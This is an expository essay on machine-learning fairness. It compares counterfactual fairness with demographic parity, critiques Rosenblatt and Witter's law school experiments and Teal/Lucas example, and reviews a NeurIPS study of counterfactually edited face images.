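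The converse depends mainly on faithfulness, the assumption that no causal effects exactly cancel out. If a predictor is independent of A and no effects have cancelled, then A has no effect on it, so it is counterfactually fair. But X − 2A satisfies parity because its two uses of A cancel, and Silva compares building such a predictor to creating an unfaithful distribution. Faithfulness is often a reasonable assumption about causes in nature, where an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but much less so about a predictor that somebody has adjusted until the gap between the groups disappeared. Many existing tools for group fairness make such adjustments, which weakens Anthis and Veitch's suggestion that developers could use these tools to enforce counterfactual fairness.

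### Parity at each level of ability

Generali Lince and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity among students of equal ability. The equivalence relies on recovering ability exactly and on redrawing the noise that affects a student's record, not on faithfulness. If a student did badly on her homework because of a noisy neighbour, the usual counterfactual would keep the neighbour and change only her group. Redrawing the noise turns a question about one student into a question about students of the same ability in the other group, so the unobservable correlation between her two sets of noise no longer matters. But her recomputed prediction may then differ from her actual one even if her group stays the same. Generali Lince and colleagues accept this because they want to average out accidents like the noisy neighbour.

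A predictor can therefore pass their test and fail the usual one. Suppose it returns ability plus noise in group 0 and ability minus noise in group 1, where the noise is symmetric around 0. Among students of equal ability, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. But a student whose noise is 1 would lose two points if she moved from group 0 to group 1 and kept the same noise.

Their simulation shows that parity across the whole population can leave some counterfactual unfairness. High ability raises a feature X in one group and lowers it in the other, much as it would if ρ were −1. Ordinary parity matches high values of X in one group with high values in the other, so it pairs able students with weak ones. A method that enforced only ordinary parity removed the gap between the groups but left 25% of the original model's counterfactual unfairness. Generali Lince and colleagues'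 method removed both, with about 18% more prediction error.

They also tried the methods on law school records, where they had to estimate ability. With a causal model like that of Kusner and colleagues, the method for ordinary parity cut counterfactual unfairness to about 9% of its original level. With a neural network instead, the same method cut the parity gap to less than 1% of its original size but made counterfactual unfairness 16.6 times as large.

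## The law school experiments and the ordering of people within groups

Rosenblatt and Witter also offer experimental evidence for the equivalence. They compared methods built for counterfactual fairness with simpler ones built for demographic parity, using the same data that Kusner and colleagues used in 2017 to illustrate counterfactual fairness.

### The data and the three levels

The data come from a Law School Admission Council survey of 163 American law schools and include the race, sex, entrance exam score (LSAT), college grade-point average and first-year law school grades of 21,790 students. The task is to predict the first-year grades from the other variables. These grades are standardized, so one unit is about one standard deviation.

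Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of causal assumption, each stronger than the one before:

- Level 1 uses only observed variables that the protected attributes do not affect. The analyst has to know which variables those are, but needs no further causal assumptions.
- Level 2 postulates hidden causes of the observed variables. For the law students, the hidden cause is "knowledge", which follows N(0,1) whatever a student's race and sex, and which influences exam scores, college grades and first-year grades. The predictor uses an estimate of each student's knowledge.
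- Level 3 postulates an equation with an error term for each observed variable. A student's exam score, for instance, is a constant plus an effect of race, an effect of sex and an error. The analyst regresses exam scores and college grades on race and sex, and predicts from what is left over (the residuals).

Kusner and colleagues built no Level 1 predictor for the law students because they believed that race and sex affect all the other variables. Their Level 2 predictor had a root mean squared error of .929, and their Level 3 predictor had one of .918. A regression on everything, including race and sex, had an error of .873, and a regression that left out race and sex had an error of .894. Kusner and colleagues tested the fairness of these two regressions only on data simulated from their fitted model. In the simulated data, changing a student's race changed the full regression's predictions,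 but changing sex made little difference, because sex had little effect on exam scores or college grades in that model.

### Six methods compared

Rosenblatt and Witter compared six methods, all using linear regression. Three are called Level 1, Level 2 and Level 3. The fourth, a full linear model, uses every variable and ignores fairness. The other two, Listing 1 and Listing 2, start from an unfair prediction and adjust it so that each person has the same relative position in the whole population as in her own group.

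Listing 1 assumes that predictions are normally distributed within each group. If ȳ is a person's unfair prediction, her new prediction is

ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μ_a)/σ_a,

where μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation in her group, and μ and σ are those of the whole population. In the test-score example, with groups of equal size, μ is 1 and σ is about 1.41. The woman in group 0 who scored 1 is one standard deviation above her group's average, so she gets 1 + 1.41 = 2.41. The man in group 1 who scored 1 is one standard deviation below his group's average and gets −0.41. This is the predictor X − 2A on a different scale, so it too is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1.

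Listing 2 drops the assumption of normality. With a misplaced inverse corrected, as in Silva's version, its formula is

ŷ = F⁻¹(F_a(ȳ)).

F_a(ȳ) is the share of a person's group with predictions no higher than hers, and F⁻¹ gives the prediction at that percentile in the whole population. Someone at the 84th percentile of her group therefore gets the prediction at the 84th percentile of the whole population.

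To test for parity, Rosenblatt and Witter divided the students into four groups by race and sex and ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the predictions and compares the groups' average ranks. The H statistic grows with the differences between the groups. The p-value is the probability of an H at least that large if the groups had the same distribution of predictions.

| Method | Prediction error | H | p-value for parity |
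|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | .933 | 221 | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | .936 | 0.346 | .951 |
| Level 3 | .908 | 69.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Listing 1 | .919 | 0.165 | .983 |
| Listing 2 | .921 | 0.035 | .998 |
| Full linear model | .881 | 829 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |

Very small p-values are strong evidence against parity. A p-value of .951 does not mean that parity has a 95% chance of holding, although Rosenblatt and Witter sometimes write as if it did. They do acknowledge that the test can miss differences between groups' distributions when the medians are the same.

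In their abstract, Rosenblatt and Witter report that the two Listings outperform all three existing algorithms "in terms of fairness, accuracy, and efficiency". This is too strong, because Level 3 predicts more accurately than either Listing, although it fails parity. The Listings predict more accurately than Levels 1 and 2, and they need no causal model. The differences in accuracy are small, since the smallest and largest of the six errors are about a twentieth of a standard deviation apart.

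"Fairness" in this comparison also means demographic parity, which the Listings achieve by design. Rosenblatt and Witter use an approximate version of counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Levels 2 and 3 meet it with ε = δ = 0 because they use only latent variables, which stay fixed in the counterfactual. The Listings do not estimate any latent variables, so Rosenblatt and Witter could not test them this way and instead rely on the trivial causal model of Theorem 4.

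### Why Levels 1 and 3 fail parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that variables unaffected by protected attributes hardly exist in practice, so their Level 1 uses exam scores and college grades and leaves out only race and sex. Silva correctly objects that this is fairness through unawareness, the opposite of Level 1 in Kusner and colleagues' 2017 paper, which included the same kind of predictor as an unfair baseline. This predictor's failure to achieve parity is therefore no evidence about counterfactual fairness, and the experiment tests two methods for achieving counterfactual fairness rather than three.

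Level 3 assumes that the residuals are independent of race and sex, but the test gives p-values of .013 for the college-grade residuals and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the exam-score residuals. Rosenblatt and Witter treat this as a weakness of the method, which "ostensibly satisfies counterfactual fairness" but violates Criteria 3.

Silva answers that such statements are meaningless if the causal model is wrong. The 2017 supplement supports him, since Kusner and colleagues wrote there that their assumptions imply demographic parity, "and that can be falsified". Regression on race and sex mainly removes differences between the groups' averages. If the residuals are more spread out or more lopsided in one group than in another, they still depend on race or sex, and the Level 3 model is false. On this reading, Level 3 was fair only in a model that the data contradict, and the parity test worked as it should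 under Theorem 5.

This seems the better reading, but Rosenblatt and Witter still have a practical point. By their description, their Level 3 follows the model that Kusner and colleagues had proposed for the same data, and a simple check of group distributions was enough to reveal the problem. The p-value makes the problem look larger than it is, though. Level 3's H statistic is about a twelfth of the full model's, so the method removed most of the differences in average rank between groups.

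Data from a known causal model would help to show whether a poor result comes from the method or from a wrong causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter generated such data for an imaginary healthcare problem. They also ran the experiments on loan records, using a causal model they built by hand. They say that both sets of results agree with those for the law students, but they give no figures for either in the paper and refer readers to the code repository.

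### Keeping people in order

The experiments led Rosenblatt and Witter to propose their own standard. A predictor preserves group ordering if it ranks the people within each protected group in the same order as the original, possibly unfair, labels. They reason that someone who does better than another person under the same unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone. They add that stable rankings make a fair algorithm more transparent and easier to trust.

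The argument assumes that everyone in a group faces the same unfair conditions. If discrimination lowered one Black student's exam score by ten points and didn't affect another's, ranking them by raw score would preserve part of the unfairness.

Rosenblatt and Witter drew 40 Black men at random from the law school data and plotted their order under each of the six methods. The full model and the two Listings gave the same order, because the Listings only stretch or shift the full model's predictions within a group. The order changed drastically at Levels 1, 2 and 3. Rosenblatt and Witter were surprised that Level 2 disagreed with the Listings, and asked how algorithms that are "fair under the same definitions" could treat individuals so differently.

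Part of the answer is that more than one predictor can satisfy each definition. In the test-score example, X − 2A and its negative, 2A − X, both satisfy demographic parity, and both are counterfactually fair if ρ = 1, but they rank people in opposite orders.

Silva finds the unstable rankings unsurprising because each method filters the data differently and law school grades are hard to predict. To make the point without counterfactual fairness, he applied Listing 2 to the students' true first-year grades and to the full regression's predictions of those grades. The two rankings matched poorly in samples of 40 Black students. He concludes that there is little reason to preserve the full model's ranking when it predicts the true ranking so poorly.

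That is a good argument against treating the full model's order as the right one. It is less convincing as an explanation of the original plot, because Rosenblatt and Witter compared predictions with one another, whereas Silva compared them with outcomes, which depend a lot on chance. Different information can explain Level 2, which replaces exam scores and college grades with a single estimate of knowledge.

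It does not explain Level 3. Within a group, Level 3 subtracts one fixed amount from everyone's exam score and another from everyone's college grades, so it can change the order only by weighting the two differently from the full model. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result about least-squares regression, implies that the weights should be identical if both methods use the same data and the same race and sex variables. In that case, Level 3 should have ranked the 40 men exactly as the full model did.

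The published plot may therefore reflect how Rosenblatt and Witter fitted their regressions. They used Adam, an iterative procedure that can stop before it reaches the best fit. Their Level 1 error is also odd, because leaving out race and sex gave a lower error than Level 3 in 2017 but a higher one in 2023. Silva writes that he does not understand what their Level 3 is doing.

### Teal and Lucas

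Rosenblatt and Witter use Proposition 9 to try to show that counterfactual fairness can conflict with group ordering. Their example has two people, Teal and Lucas. The protected attribute is height, the latent variable U is charm, and the prediction is success or failure. A coin flip makes either Lucas charming (World A) or Teal charming (World B). The predictor outputs 1 for short people who are charming and 0 for short people who are not, and it does the reverse for tall people.

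| | World A, short | World A, tall | World B, short | World B, tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lucas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Before anyone knows the result of the coin flip, Teal and Lucas each have a 50% chance of a favourable prediction, whether short or tall. The distributions match, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. But for either result of the coin flip, a change of height switches both predictions and reverses their order.

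The example exploits the difference between the 2017 definition and the stricter version that Kusner and colleagues considered and declined,

P(Ŷ_a = Ŷ_a′ | X = x, A = a) = 1.

The predictor fails this version because changing height always changes the prediction. Kusner and colleagues thought the two versions were the same whenever the predictor is a deterministic function of U and X. This holds for their own algorithm, which uses only variables that A does not affect, but not in general. If X contained a copy of height, the predictor could use the copy instead. It would then be a deterministic function of U and X, but it would meet one version and fail the other.

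Silva says that the two versions differ only in "essentially useless scenarios", and this is one of them. Whoever runs the predictor has to know who is charming. Once charm is part of the record, a charming short person has a prediction of 1 and a counterfactual prediction of 0, so the predictor is unfair under both versions.

Silva objects that the example links two people's latent variables, since Lucas is charming exactly when Teal is not, and counterfactual fairness does not involve such links. But the example would work without the link. If a separate coin flip decided each person's charm, the two would differ half the time, and in those cases a change of height would still reverse their order.

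A bigger problem is that the example does not support Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that the two standards are "mutually exclusive". In the same model, the predictor Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair and puts the more charming person ahead at either height. The standards do conflict in the test-score example when ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1, because a fair predictor based on score and group is then constant and ranks no one above anyone else.

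Such a conflict seems to be a problem for Theorem 4. The Listings satisfy demographic parity and preserve the order of people within groups, so they cannot be counterfactually fair in a causal model where doing both is incompatible with counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter reply that this does not refute the theorem, because the theorem's proof uses a trivial causal model. Silva thinks it refutes the theorem directly, because the theorem's modification leaves every prediction unchanged.

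Rosenblatt and Witter's reply works if the theorem guarantees only that some causal model makes the predictor fair. But the reply also answers their question about Level 2. Level 2 and the Listings meet the same definition of fairness under different causal models. Level 2 is fair in a model where knowledge drives grades, whereas the Listings are fair in a model built around their own output.

### A test on photographs

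The law school experiments did not test whether enforcing a group standard makes predictions fairer in an independently chosen causal model. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, from the 2024 machine learning conference NeurIPS, comes closer to such a test, but it uses equalized odds rather than demographic parity as its group standard, so it does not test Theorem 4 itself.

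The researchers took test photographs from two collections of faces, CelebA and LFW, and used an image editor that follows written instructions to make women look like men and men look like women. Five people checked the results and discarded most, leaving 230 usable images for CelebA and 144 for LFW. Five others judged that the edits changed apparent sex correctly in over 96% of cases and preserved hair colour and smiling in about 94% or more.

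The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Counterfactual disparity is the percentage of image pairs for which the prediction changes with the edit. The group gap is the largest difference between the sexes, in percentage points, in how often people with the same true label get a given prediction. The study compared an ordinary classifier with five methods for group fairness:

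| Method | CelebA: counterfactual disparity | CelebA: group gap | LFW: counterfactual disparity | LFW: group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Data balancing (SS) | 9.13 | 42.95 | 18.19 | 6.75 |
| Reweighting (RW) | 5.50 | 24.21 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
| Covariance penalty (COV) | 7.72 | 34.04 | 16.43 | 6.99 |
| Feature distillation (MFD) | 4.61 | 19.00 | 16.07 | 2.15 |
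| Label-bias correction (LBC) | 6.24 | 22.61 | 15.76 | 3.56 |

The researchers conclude that the group methods have "a minimal impact" on counterfactual disparity. This fits the results on LFW, where feature distillation cut the group gap by 72% but counterfactual disparity by only 11%, and two methods slightly increased the disparity. It doesn't fit the results on CelebA, where all five methods reduced the disparity and feature distillation cut it by more than half. Enforcing group fairness sometimes helped individuals substantially, but the size of the group gap was a poor predictor of how much.

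Training directly for counterfactual fairness had the opposite problem. A method that trains the classifier to respond alike to the original and edited photographs cut counterfactual disparity to 2.53 on CelebA and 9.20 on LFW, but widened the group gap to 51.01 and 8.74. On CelebA, the classifier had come to rely more on hair length, which the edits were not supposed to change. Changing only hair length flipped 20.4% of its predictions, compared with 15.3% for the ordinary classifier. When the researchers also trained it to imitate the ordinary classifier's average response to each pair of photographs, the flip rate fell to 10.9% and the group gap to 13.23, while counterfactual disparity rose only to 4.44.
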